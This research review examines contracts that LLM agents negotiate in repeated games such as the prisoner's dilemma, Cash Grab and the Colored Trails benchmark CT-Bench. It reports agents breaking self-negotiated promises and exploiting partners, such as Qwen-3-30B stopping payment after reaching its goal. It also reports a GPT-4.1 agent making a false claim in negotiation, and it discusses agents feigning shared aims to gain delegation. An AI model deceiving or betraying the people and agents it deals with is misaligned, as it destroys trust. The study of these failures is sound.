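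Some actions, such as moving around, are neither required nor forbidden. Schiavone treats a disallowed action as a sign that the offender has stopped honouring the contract, and so expects compensation will usually be impossible. The commitment section stays in each model's input during play, reminding the agent that it made a promise and that the deal looked favourable at the time.

Unlike this outline, the full template in Schiavone's appendix has no section for disallowed actions. It instead lists terms that no contract may include, such as new penalties or changes to the scoring. Its sample sharing clauses have the players "notionally" redistribute their rewards after the game. Such a contract sets out a plan and a promise, but it doesn't change the payoffs unless something carries out the transfers. Schiavone acknowledges in the template that the contract mainly helps the agents coordinate.

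### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Schiavone tested the protocol on Gemini 2.0 Flash and on its "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers. Each payoff was one point lower than in CoopEval, so mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection earned nothing. Before each ten-round game, the models negotiated for three iterations. Schiavone ran each condition three times, with the models' randomness set close to zero.

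The agents reached an agreement every time. The thinking model achieved the highest possible joint score, 20 points, with or without a contract. The standard model stayed in mutual defection without a contract and scored 20 with one.

A joint score of 20 means that both players cooperated in all ten rounds. In the last round, either player could have earned 2 points instead of 1 by defecting while the other cooperated, without risking retaliation. The players therefore kept to a contract that a purely self-interested player would have broken. But the thinking model also cooperated in the last round without a contract, so its cooperation there did not depend on having signed one.

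Schiavone suggests that a contract stores a plan worked out in advance, so a weaker model doesn't have to work it out again in every round. That would explain why only the standard model needed a contract. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the contract from the effect of the conversation that produced it, because it had no condition in which the models talked without signing anything. The conversation alone might have helped, since Lorè and colleagues found that one-sentence messages were enough to raise cooperation in repeated games.

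The template may also have suggested the answer. Schiavone says that the contract structure contains no game-specific information, but the version in the appendix names the iterated prisoner's dilemma and gives a sample definition of "Mutual Cooperation". It also defines the two actions of Cash Grab, Schiavone's other test game. The models without a contract presumably saw none of this. A fairer comparison would have given them the template too but had them play without negotiating. Because the runs were almost deterministic, the three repetitions of each condition add little to a single observation.

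### Letting agents choose only the payment

In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave agents much less to negotiate, but had software carry out the agreed payments. They fixed the form of the contract for each game. In each round, a randomly chosen agent could propose the contract and set the size of the payment, and then all the agents voted. If the contract passed, the transfers took place at the end of the round. The main results come from GPT-4, which is several generations old.

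In their prisoner's dilemma, two coconut sellers each set a low or a high price. Both earn $20 if both prices are low and $10 if both are high. If the prices differ, the seller with the high price earns $30 and the other earns nothing. These are the CoopEval payoffs multiplied by ten, with the low price as cooperation. In a sample run, GPT-4 proposed that a seller who sets the high price should pay the other $15. This is the *M* = 1.5 contract at ten times the scale, and GPT-4 correctly calculated that breaking it would leave a seller with $15 instead of $20.

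Yan and colleagues report that pairs of agents settled on mutual cooperation after one round on average. They also report that contracts raised the total reward from 20 to 60, but this doesn't match the payoffs in the sample run, where two sellers can earn at most $40 between them. The finding that the agents cooperated is more believable than the reported 200% gain.

In the public goods game, each agent invests up to $100 in a common fund, which grows by 20% and is divided equally. With contracts, everyone invested the full amount in eight of the ten runs, and the average total gain rose from $60 to $84. The reported averages imply groups of five, so the maximum gain would be $100. GPT-4 agents therefore invested a good deal even without a contract, and contracts closed about 60% of the remaining gap to the maximum.

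A sample proposal from this game shows how an agent can get the payment wrong. GPT-4 suggested that anyone who invested less than $100 should pay the others $50. This is enough with two investors, because an investor who puts in nothing saves $100 but loses $60 in returns, for a net gain of $40. With five investors, the lost return is only $24, so an investor who puts in nothing gains $76 and is still $26 ahead after the payment. GPT-4 kept the payment low to avoid discouraging others from signing. But an agent that intends to comply never pays, so it has little reason to object to a larger payment.

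Yan and colleagues also used Harvest, in which four agents collect apples on a grid. Apples grow faster near other apples, so stripping a patch bare reduces later harvests. Under the contract, an agent that ate an apple with fewer than four neighbouring apples paid the other agents. The average total reward over five runs rose by about a third, from 10.32 to 13.72, and the apples lasted 18 rounds instead of 13.

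When the researchers let the agents choose whom to contract with and for how long, the agents performed worse. GPT-4 agents sometimes agreed not to pick the apples near them, picked them anyway, and had to pay. Yan and colleagues concluded that simple contracts worked better for the models of the time.

Newer models also have trouble when more of the terms are open. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had agents acting as a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in plain language. The customer had private information about its budget and needs, and the supplier about its costs and the risk of losing stock. The researchers judged each contract by what the two sides could expect to gain if each complied for as long as the other did. When conditions were predictable, the agents found contracts that benefited both sides.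 In one highly uncertain setting, only three of the nine model pairings did.

The models there did worse than a simple negotiating rule that starts with an ambitious target, lowers it as the deadline approaches and accepts the first offer that meets it. They also left out what should happen if something went wrong, such as a lost delivery, unless someone prompted them to include it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) likewise reports that agents perform poorly when the parties' positions differ. The perfect agreement rate in Schiavone's experiment is therefore probably due in large part to the game, in which both players are in the same position and have no private information.

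### When one party refuses

A player can gain or lose by refusing a contract, depending on what the others do next. In CoopEval's three-player public goods game, everyone gets 1.5 units if all contribute and 1 unit if nobody does. If a single refusal cancels the contract and nobody contributes, the player who refused gets 1 instead of 1.5. But if the other two sign anyway and both contribute, the player who refused keeps its own unit and receives another from the pot, for a total of 2. The two who signed get 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed.

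Schiavone's protocol and CoopEval require every agent to accept the deal, which removes the reward for staying out. But this also lets any one agent block the deal, whether for a good reason, by mistake or to hold out for better terms.

The requirement also works only if the others stop cooperating when the contract fails. In the coconut game, GPT-4 reasoned that it would set the low price even if the other seller rejected its contract. That was a mistake, because without a contract the high price earns more whatever the other seller does. It would also have given the other seller a reason to reject the contract, since the other seller could have earned $30 by rejecting it and setting the high price, but only $20 by signing and complying.

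One agent's refusal can also spread. In one of the public goods runs, Yan and colleagues saw an agent contribute nothing and vote against the proposed contracts. Other agents copied it, contributions fell and the group gave up on contracts. It is unclear whether the first agent's vote was enough to block a contract or whether others had to join it. Yan and colleagues write that a contract needed unanimous consent, but the prompt in their sample run told the agent that a majority was enough.

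Majority rule prevents a single agent from blocking an agreement, but it binds agents that voted against the terms. This is fairly harmless when the contract has a fixed form that only penalises uncooperative actions. But if the agents can write any terms, a majority could vote to take money from the rest.

Another option is to let willing agents contract among themselves. Yan and colleagues tried this in Harvest by allowing only half of the players to make contracts. Those players earned 1.43 points more per game than the outsiders, on average. The outsiders responded by picking apples more aggressively, even when the researchers had explained the contracts to them. The contracting players' advantage also shrank over time. The total reward was 11.84, compared with 10.32 when nobody could make contracts and 13.72 when everyone could.

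In this experiment, unlike in the public goods example, agents did not gain by staying outside the agreement. One possible reason is that agents in Harvest used contracts to spread out and keep competitors away from their own apples, so part of the benefit went only to those who signed. A shared pot is divided among everyone, so excluding an agent that doesn't sign is much harder.

### Larger groups

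Schiavone expects the protocol to become extremely expensive with more than 100 agents. Each agent gets the same number of turns to speak and reads the whole history before every proposal. If each agent makes three proposals, two agents make six and read earlier proposals 15 times in total. A hundred agents make 300 proposals and read earlier ones 44,850 times, which is about 3,000 times as much reading for a group 50 times larger. The agents also speak one at a time, so adding computers would do little to shorten the talks.

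Unanimity becomes harder to reach with more agents. If each agent independently accepts a proposal with 99% probability, two agents both accept it 98% of the time, but a hundred agents all accept it only 37% of the time. The contract may also become longer. A plan that gives every agent an action in each of ten rounds has 20 entries for two agents and 1,000 for a hundred.

Schiavone suggests appointing a few agents as proposers, which would shorten the talks but give those agents more power. In the formal model of Christoffersen and colleagues, the single proposer can keep the whole gain from cooperation. Yan and colleagues instead drew a new proposer at random in every round. Over many rounds, this gives each agent about the same number of turns, but in a game played once, whoever is drawn has the advantage. In CoopEval, all the players propose at once and then vote. This avoids the long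 sequence of turns, but each player still has to read every proposal.

Schiavone's other suggestion borrows from liquid democracy, in which people can either vote directly or pass their vote to someone they trust. An agent could let another agent with similar aims make proposals on its behalf, so that a few delegates would negotiate for everyone. Schiavone warns that this could lead an agent to pretend to share another's aims in order to speak for it.

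An agent could protect itself by delegating only the right to propose and keeping its vote on the final contract. It would then have to read one text instead of hundreds, and a dishonest delegate could not bind it to bad terms. But a hundred agents would still have to approve the contract, and any one of them could block it. Neither Schiavone nor Yan and colleagues tested any of these arrangements on a large group. Schiavone's games had two or three players, and the groups in Yan and colleagues' work were about as small.

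## Agreements that need a plan as well as a payment

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do the same thing in every round, so their agreement needs only a large enough payment. Other shared tasks fail when everybody does the same thing. If three agents share a machine that serves only two at a time, their agreement has to settle who waits, for how long, and what the waiting agent gets in return.

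Cash Grab, the second game in which Schiavone tested contracts, has this structure. Each of three players chooses to take or to wait, without seeing the others' choices. The payoffs depend on how many players take:

| Players who take | Payoff to each taker | Payoff to each waiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 0 |

### Who waits

Taking earns 3 if both of the other players wait, 2 if one of them takes, and 0 if both take. Waiting always earns 0, so taking is weakly dominant. If all three players reason this way, they all take and get nothing.

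If all three players take, each gets 0, and this is an equilibrium because a player who switches to waiting still gets 0. It is also an equilibrium for two players to take while the third waits. A taker who switches to waiting drops from 2 to 0, and a waiter who switches to taking still gets 0 because all three then take. This outcome has the highest total payoff, so the best joint outcome is stable without any payment, unlike mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. There are three such equilibria, one for each possible waiter, and each player prefers the two in which someone else waits.

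The waiter earns the same whatever it chooses, but its choice decides whether the others get 2 points each or nothing. Schiavone similarly points out that agents without a contract may face several options that are equally good for them but very different for the others. Even a tiny payment for waiting would give the waiter a reason to wait.

The players also need something to distinguish them. Three copies of one model that receive the same prompt and run with almost no randomness will tend to choose the same action, and in Cash Grab identical choices earn 0. Player numbers solve this if the players share a rule for using them, such as Player 0 waiting first.

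Choosing at random would also help. If each player tossed a fair coin in every round, the probability that exactly one would take is 3/8, and the same is true for exactly two. The expected total is 3/8 × 3 + 3/8 × 4 = 2.625 points per round, or about 26 over ten rounds. A selfish player wouldn't toss the coin, because taking never does worse than waiting, but 26 is still a useful baseline for judging a negotiated plan.

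### Four schedules for ten rounds

Schiavone's agents played ten rounds, which gave them several ways to share the cash:

| Plan | Total | Points per player | Effect on a waiter who takes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One taker per round, in rotation | 30 | 12, 9, 9 | Gains 2 |
| Two takers per round, in rotation | 40 | 14, 14, 12 | No change |
| The same two take every round | 40 | 20, 20, 0 | No change |
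| The same two take and each pays the waiter ⅔ | 40 | 13⅓ each | Loses 1⅓ |

With rotating pairs, one player waits four times and the others three times, because ten is not divisible by three. The player who waits most still gets 12 points, as much as the luckiest player gets when single takers rotate. So no player has a reason to prefer the single-taker plan, whichever place it expects in the rotation.

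Rotating pairs are also easier to sustain. Two players taking while the third waits is an equilibrium of the single round, so nobody gains by breaking the schedule alone. When only one player is supposed to take, each of the other two can get 2 points instead of 0 by taking as well. If both do, all three get nothing. A rotation of single takers therefore needs a penalty or the threat of retaliation, and retaliation is impossible after the last round.

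Of these plans, only having a fixed pair pay the waiter shares the cash fairly in a single encounter. But it depends on real payments, which Schiavone's experiment didn't have. The players could also rotate pairs for nine rounds, which gives them 12 points each, and have the takers pay the waiter in the tenth.

### What the agents agreed on

Without a contract, both models struggled to escape the outcome in which all three players take. The reasoning model started taking turns, but only late in the game. With a contract, both models cooperated immediately, apart from some interruptions that Schiavone thinks were probably due to randomness.

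The agents with contracts settled on one taker per round. They earned between 25 and 30 points in total, close to the 26 that three players could expect from tossing coins, while rotating pairs would have earned 40. The contracts helped selfish agents avoid an outcome in which they earned nothing, but set out a poor plan for sharing the rounds.

Schiavone reports that the contracts' clauses on deviations applied at the points where cooperation paused. Each round in which everyone takes, or everyone waits, yields 3 points fewer than the agreed plan, so a clause that suspends cooperation after a mistake can lose more points than the mistake itself.

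### Testing whether a contract stores a plan

The Cash Grab results fit Schiavone's idea that a contract stores a plan. Agents with a contract in their input cooperated from the first round, and the model without a reasoning stage did about as well as the model with one.

The results give less support to the idea that the agents computed a good plan in advance. Given a contract, even the reasoning model agreed to a plan worth three-quarters as much as the best one. The agents also couldn't improve the contract once play began, because Schiavone's protocol allows negotiation only beforehand. After four rounds, for example, keeping the rotation of single takers would have given each of the three players 6 more points over the remaining six rounds, while switching to rotating pairs would have given each of them 8.

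Some of the planning may also have come from the template. One of its sample definitions is of "Successful Coordination", which means that exactly two players chose "Take", the best outcome in Cash Grab. Its example of a turn-based strategy has one participant act in odd rounds and another in even rounds, while everyone else does something different until their turn. The agents' plan looks more like this example than like the definition. If they saw the template as it appears in the appendix, they may have copied the idea of a rotation and overlooked the hint that two players should take at once.

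Three further conditions would separate these explanations:

- **A ready-made contract.** Agents that took no part in the talks receive the finished text. If they do equally well, having a stored plan is enough.
- **Talks without a contract.** The agents negotiate, but the contract and the conversation disappear from their input before play. Any drop in their scores would show how much they rely on the text.
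- **A different planner.** The reasoning model negotiates and the standard model plays. This would show whether a stronger model can prepare a plan for a weaker one.

Schiavone ran none of these. The experiment shows that the contracted agents started cooperating sooner, but not how much of the plan they devised themselves.

### Taking turns without a contract

Repeated games in which players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones provide more evidence that planning is a separate difficulty. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used one called the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players choose between football and ballet. If they choose differently, both get nothing. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the first gets 7 and the second gets 10. People who play this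 game repeatedly often end up alternating between football and ballet.

The researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options for ten rounds. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half of the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points, but alternating with the program would have earned it 85, from 10 points in five rounds and 7 in the other five. The program would also have scored more. Changing the names of the options, the unit of payment, the cover story or the payoffs didn't make GPT-4 alternate.

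GPT-4 could predict the program's moves but didn't use those predictions when choosing its own. When the researchers asked it for the program's next move, it was correct from the fifth round on. When it only observed a game between two other players, its predictions were correct from the third.

Asking GPT-4 for a prediction before each choice reduced the problem. With this prompt, which Akata and colleagues call social chain-of-thought, GPT-4 began to alternate in the fifth round. They also had 195 people play against GPT-4 with or without the prompt. In the Battle of the Sexes, those who played against the prompted version matched its choices more often and scored higher.

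Predicting the next move may not help two agents start a rotation, though it helps one agent follow a rotation the other already uses. Suppose each agent expects the other to repeat its last move. If they begin with different choices, both switch and miss each other again. If they meet at the football match, each expects football next time, so both keep choosing it.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) explains the difference in theory. Under its assumptions, agents that learn to predict the next move accurately and respond to it end up close to an equilibrium of the single round. To reach an equilibrium of the whole game, such as a shared rotation, they need to predict the other player's strategy over many rounds and plan their own.

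A contract can provide the plan that such agents lack. If an agent in Cash Grab has a schedule of rotating pairs in its input and expects the others to follow it, doing its own part is a best reply in each round. A rotation of single takers would fail, because an agent that expects exactly one other player to take does better by taking too.

### What newer models do

The models Akata and colleagues tested are now old (GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models), but *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still uses the GPT-4 result to illustrate how models handle coordination games.

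Later studies provide only indirect evidence on turn-taking. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet approached perfect coordination in a repeated Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. But coordination here means making matching choices, so two agents that always go to the football match coordinate perfectly even though one of them gets the worse deal every time.

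Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with little difference between developers. These rates combine six games, including two versions of the Battle of the Sexes and matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. It is therefore impossible to tell from them whether the models took turns. The strongest models also played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy.

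Frequent switching between cooperating and defecting can look like turn-taking when it isn't. Granite 3.3 8B, like Qwen 2.5 7B, switched almost every round when Lorè and colleagues had it play without messages. In Snowdrift, one of the games, a player gets 5 points for being the only one to defect, 3 if both cooperate, 1 for being the only one to cooperate and 0 if both defect. Two players who take turns defecting average 3 points per round, the same as if both always cooperated.

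Of the pairs in which both agents switched every round, 88% of the Qwen pairs and 80% of the Granite pairs alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. These pairs averaged only 1.5 points per round.

In Cash Grab, the reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found a rotation without a contract or a prompt to predict the others' moves, which is a small sign of progress. But it took a long time for a ten-round game, and the model is also old. GPT-4's failure is well documented, but it is weak evidence about how the models of late 2026 would behave.

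### What the terms leave out

A schedule covers only the case where every player follows it. If a player in Cash Grab takes when it should have waited, the contract has to specify whether the rotation continues as before or the offender waits again to make up for the lost round. The contract can safely ignore a player that waits when it should have taken, because that player loses 2 points and its partner gains 1.

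In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. When Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again. A contract clause that treats a single wrong move as a mistake could have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this in Cash Grab.

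A contract that lists the required actions for every possible course of play grows very quickly as rounds are added. Each round of Cash Grab has eight possible combinations of actions, so a contract covering ten rounds would need about 153 million entries, one for each history that could precede a round. A general rule such as "keep to the schedule whatever has happened" covers every history in one line, but it lets a player disrupt a round without any consequence.

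*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economics of contracts to explain why such gaps are normal. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every state of the world. In practice, people fail to think of every situation, or find it too expensive to write them all down. The paper's example is a seemingly complete promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, which doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas.

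Parties can't enforce some terms, even if they think of them, because nobody can verify the facts those terms depend on. In Cash Grab, everyone can see when a player takes out of turn, so a clause can depend on that action. But a deliberate move looks the same as a mistake, so the clause can't reliably depend on the player's reason.

A party may also leave a gap on purpose, because asking for a clause about a risk would reveal the risk and weaken its bargaining position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this reason applies less obviously when a designer gives an AI system its goals, since the two don't bargain over terms. It applies directly to agents that negotiate with each other. In the catering negotiations described earlier, the supplier had private information about the risk of losing stock, so it had a reason not to mention lost deliveries. The models may have overlooked the issue,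 but a selfish supplier could have left it out deliberately.

A clear, measurable term can make a contract worse. A garage might pay its mechanics for each repair because repairs are easier to count than advice is to check. The mechanics then have a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Agents that pay each other for whatever is easiest to count could have the same problem.

### What fills the gaps

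The parties can plan to renegotiate when they learn more. This would have let the Cash Grab agents replace their rotation of single takers with a better one. But the old contract remains in force until everyone accepts the new one, so a player can hold out for a larger share of an improvement that would benefit everyone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the initial terms therefore shape the later bargain. Players who expect to revise their plan could agree in advance to divide any gain equally.

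Another solution is to give one party the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Economists recommend giving this right to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint result. In Cash Grab, the three players have equal influence, so they could rotate the right along with the waiting. The player in charge might favour itself, but that is better than all three players interpreting the gap differently and taking.

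Human contracts also rely on terms that nobody writes down. Suppose a mover is hired to carry boxes across a room, paid by the box, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or getting a bad reputation, and the mover might also feel guilty. A robot that earns points only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. For people, courts and customs supply the missing term, and both sides can safely sign an incomplete contract because they can predict roughly what that term will be.

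The right action depends on the circumstances, so no fixed rule about vases would be enough. Most people would accept a broken vase if the boxes contain medical supplies for injured patients, but they might not if the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore argue that AI systems must be able to predict what a community would condemn in a particular case.

Language models have probably made part of this easier since 2018. They learn from human writing, so a model may well infer that a mover should avoid the vase. But two models could fill the same gap in a contract with different terms, and each would have a reason to prefer the reading that favours its own user. An agent that maximises only its own score can also recognise an unwritten term and still gain by ignoring it. A human mover expects to suffer for breaking the vase, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield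 consider such outside penalties difficult to transfer to AI. They suggest building systems that count a community's disapproval as a loss.

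## Contracts written as code, as records and in plain language

Two agents that have reached a deal can record it as data that software reads and carries out, as a structured summary, or as the conversation in which they agreed. The form determines who interprets the terms during play, and may also affect what the agents do in situations the terms don't cover. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues compared three kinds of contract in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, adapts Colored Trails, a board game that researchers have used to study bargaining since at least 2004.

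### A board with two colours of chips

The board is a four-by-four grid. Both players start in the top-left corner and try to reach the bottom-right one, and both corners are green. Of the other 14 tiles, seven are red and seven are blue. To step onto a tile, a player gives up one chip of that tile's colour. The first player, P-Red, starts with 14 red chips, and the second, P-Blue, with 14 blue ones. Each also has two green chips, but neither has any of the other's colour.

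A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and otherwise it scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that spends a chip on each move keeps 10 of its 16 chips and scores 70. Wyse and colleagues calculate the normalised joint reward by dividing the pair's total score by 140, the most that two players can score together.

The 80 boards are of three types:

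- On 20 independent boards, each player has a route it can pay for alone.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, neither player does, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, P-Red can reach the goal alone, but P-Blue needs at least one red chip.

Two players that never helped each other could therefore score up to 140 on the independent boards and 70 on the asymmetric ones, but nothing on the mutually dependent ones. Their average normalised reward would be at most 0.5. The results are better judged against 0.5 than against zero, because only the reward above 0.5 has to come from cooperation.

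In the main version of the game, players can't give each other chips, only promise to pay for a certain number of each other's moves, such as two moves onto red tiles in exchange for two onto blue ones. When the partner attempts such a move, the player that made the promise decides whether to pay. Paying uses up a chip, worth 5 points at the end, and refusing carries no penalty.

Players are most tempted to refuse each other chips when the goal is near. If both tiles next to the goal are red, P-Blue needs a red chip for its second-to-last move. By then, P-Red may no longer need anything from P-Blue.

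The prompt told each model that it was selfish, cared only about its own score and should cooperate only if it strictly benefited. It also gave each model both players' best routes and the chips each route required. The models therefore had little need to search for paths, and each could see how much the other depended on it.

### One move under each contract

Before the first move, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. If they failed to agree, they played without one. They could still make non-binding promises throughout. Every contract type used a judge model, Qwen-3-235B, but its role differed by type.

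Suppose P-Blue wants to step onto a red tile at (2,0), in the third row of the first column. Without a contract, P-Blue needs an earlier promise from P-Red, which P-Red can break.

Under a tile contract, the players negotiate which tiles each will pay for. The judge then turns the result into JSON, a text format for structured data, and both players must accept this version. The entry for the move would be:

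`"(2,0)": {"giver": "P-Red", "receiver": "P-Blue", "color": "Red"}`

When P-Blue attempts the move, the software finds the entry and takes a red chip from P-Red without asking P-Red. If P-Red has no red chip left, its score becomes zero. The agents fill in a fixed form and write no code, so the contract is a record that a program reads.

Under a plain-language contract, the players negotiate the same kind of deal, but nobody writes a final version. The game keeps the whole conversation, and the judge rereads it at every turn to decide whether the agreement covers the proposed move. If the judge finds that P-Red agreed to give P-Blue a chip for (2,0), the chip moves automatically, as it does under a tile contract. Otherwise, P-Blue gets no chip from the contract for this move.

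A points contract does not include (2,0). Each player can offer the other between 0 and 20 points, and owes them if it reaches the goal. If P-Blue offers 10, it still needs a non-binding promise of payment from P-Red to cross the red tile, but P-Red now has a reason to keep that promise. P-Red gives up 5 points by paying and collects 10 if P-Blue then reaches the goal. The software transfers the points at the end of the game.

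The tile and plain-language contracts settle who pays for a move. The points contract, which is closest to the side payments in CoopEval, changes what each player gains from the other's success. It works only if each player notices the new incentive and acts on it.

### Results for six models

Wyse and colleagues tested six models from 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B. Each model played against a copy of itself, once on every board under every type of contract, except GPT-4.1, which played five times. The table shows the normalised joint reward and the share of promises each model broke when it had no contract.

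| Model | No contract | Tile contract | Points contract | Plain language | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 13% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 53% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 39% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 94% |
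| Reported mean | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 32% |

Without a contract, the models achieved a little over half of the possible gain from cooperation, measured from a baseline of 0.5. With a tile contract, they achieved nearly four-fifths. Tile contracts had the highest or joint-highest rate of both players finishing on 45 of the 60 boards where at least one player needed help, while playing without a contract had the highest or joint-highest rate on only six.

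Tile contracts raised the scores of GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models by 0.16 to 0.30, while the other three models' scores changed by 0.02 or less. Haiku and Maverick were already near the maximum. Qwen-3-30B had gained almost nothing from cooperation, since it scored 0.52 and both players finished in only 26% of its games, about the share of boards on which neither player needs help.

High scores without a contract can come from models failing to pursue their own interests. In the version of the game where players trade chips directly, the two Llama models made far more trades that brought them no benefit than the other models did, even though the prompt told them to be selfish. These trades raised the joint total, but a tendency to make them would be a flaw in an agent that represents somebody.

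The models studied by Shi and colleagues broke announcements they had not written, which left open whether models also break promises they make themselves. The CT-Bench models negotiated their own promises and still broke 32% of them. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable, because a CT-Bench player that breaks a promise early may still need its partner later, which gives it some reason to keep its word. Wyse and colleagues also count a promise as broken if a player has run out of chips, though players start with many more than they need.

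Most of the results come from one run per board. When GPT-4.1 played every board five times, the ranking of the contracts stayed the same, and scores varied about twice as much between boards as between repeated runs on the same board. For plain-language contracts, the share of games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points between the single run and the five runs, compared with about 3 or less for tile and points contracts.

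### Reliable and unreliable partners

Two copies of one model tend to behave alike, so Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku and with Qwen-3-30B. These pairs played on the mutually dependent boards, and each model went first in half of the games. The table lists their average scores in order of play.

| First and second player | No contract | Tile contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 + 60.5 = 130.0 | 60.0 + 60.0 = 120.0 |
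| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 + 70.5 = 133.5 | 60.8 + 59.0 = 119.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 + 8.0 = 8.0 | 54.0 + 47.2 = 101.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 + 3.2 = 54.7 | 65.2 + 48.5 = 113.7 |

Tile contracts helped most where one partner was unreliable. Without a contract, Qwen-3-30B as first player kept 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1, which kept 34 of 43. Qwen let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, reached the goal and then stopped paying in return. As second player, Qwen turned down GPT-4.1's offers, and usually neither finished.

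When GPT-4.1 played with Haiku, the tile contract lowered the pair's total score by 10 to 14 points. Without the contract, Haiku kept every promise, while GPT-4.1 broke between a fifth and a third of its promises and finished 7.5 to 9 points ahead. The contract almost eliminated that lead. It therefore protected the more honest partner, but mostly by lowering GPT-4.1's score, since Haiku's hardly changed.

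Two copies of Haiku averaged 70 points each on these boards without a contract, the highest possible result, and 65 with one. Partners that keep their word gain nothing from a tile contract, and can lose points if they agree on the wrong tiles or disagree over the terms. But an agent doesn't know whether a new partner will keep its word, and the contract prevents much larger losses than it causes.

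### Why plain-language deals did worse

Players scored 0.75 overall with plain-language contracts and 0.77 without a contract, a difference too small to be clear. The harm is clearer on the mutually dependent boards, where both players finished in 46% of games with a plain-language contract, 61% without a contract and 79% with a tile contract.

Misreading by the judge doesn't seem to be the cause. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved and found three errors, all from confusing a tile with a neighbouring one. The check couldn't detect valid moves that the judge had refused, which would do more to strand a player. But players used about 2.6 covered tiles per game under both tile and plain-language contracts, and the number should have been lower under the plain-language ones if the judge had often refused valid moves.

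The difference came from what the players did about the tiles their contract left out. On a mutually dependent board, each player needs two chips from the other, so the pair needs four. A contract that covers 2.6 moves leaves them short, and they have to arrange the rest through promises. With a tile contract, they proposed an average of 3.0 such arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with a plain-language contract.

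When models turned down a further arrangement, they cited the contract as a reason in 94% of cases under plain-language contracts and 74% under tile contracts. Wyse and colleagues conclude that plain-language contracts anchor the models too strongly on the deal they already have. The figures fit this reading, but a model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision.

Another explanation is that the plain-language contracts gave the models no clear list of covered tiles. Each player receives such a list under a tile contract and accepts it separately, but with a plain-language contract it has to work out the final terms from a conversation full of withdrawn offers. A player could easily believe its whole route is covered when a tile is missing.

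One published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 shows how such mistakes arise. P-Red first offered to pay a red chip on a blue tile. P-Blue pointed out the error but claimed it could reach the goal alone, which was impossible on that board. P-Red accepted this claim, although its prompt contained P-Blue's route, and added a green chip to its offer. The new offer placed a red chip on the green goal tile and missed a red tile on P-Blue's route, and P-Blue corrected it. They ended with three tiles each. Anyone reading the whole conversation afterwards would have to ignore two wrong sets of tiles to find the right one.

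The experiment therefore changes two things at once, whether the contract is data or ordinary language and whether it is a final text or a long conversation. Schiavone's contracts combine a final text with ordinary language, arranged under fixed headings. A version of CT-Bench in which the judge summarized the conversation in this form and both players confirmed the summary would show which difference matters. If most of the loss disappeared, agents could avoid most of it just by writing down what they had agreed.

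When players could trade chips directly, plain-language contracts did worse still. On mutually dependent boards, pairs averaged a normalised reward of 0.64 with such a contract and 0.93 without one. With plain-language contracts, they made 1.95 trades per game, compared with 3.28 under tile contracts. Tile contracts helped less in this version, raising the average reward across all boards only from 0.81 to 0.84. Players exchange chips at once, so there is no later promise for a contract to enforce.

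### Terms that no list of tiles can hold

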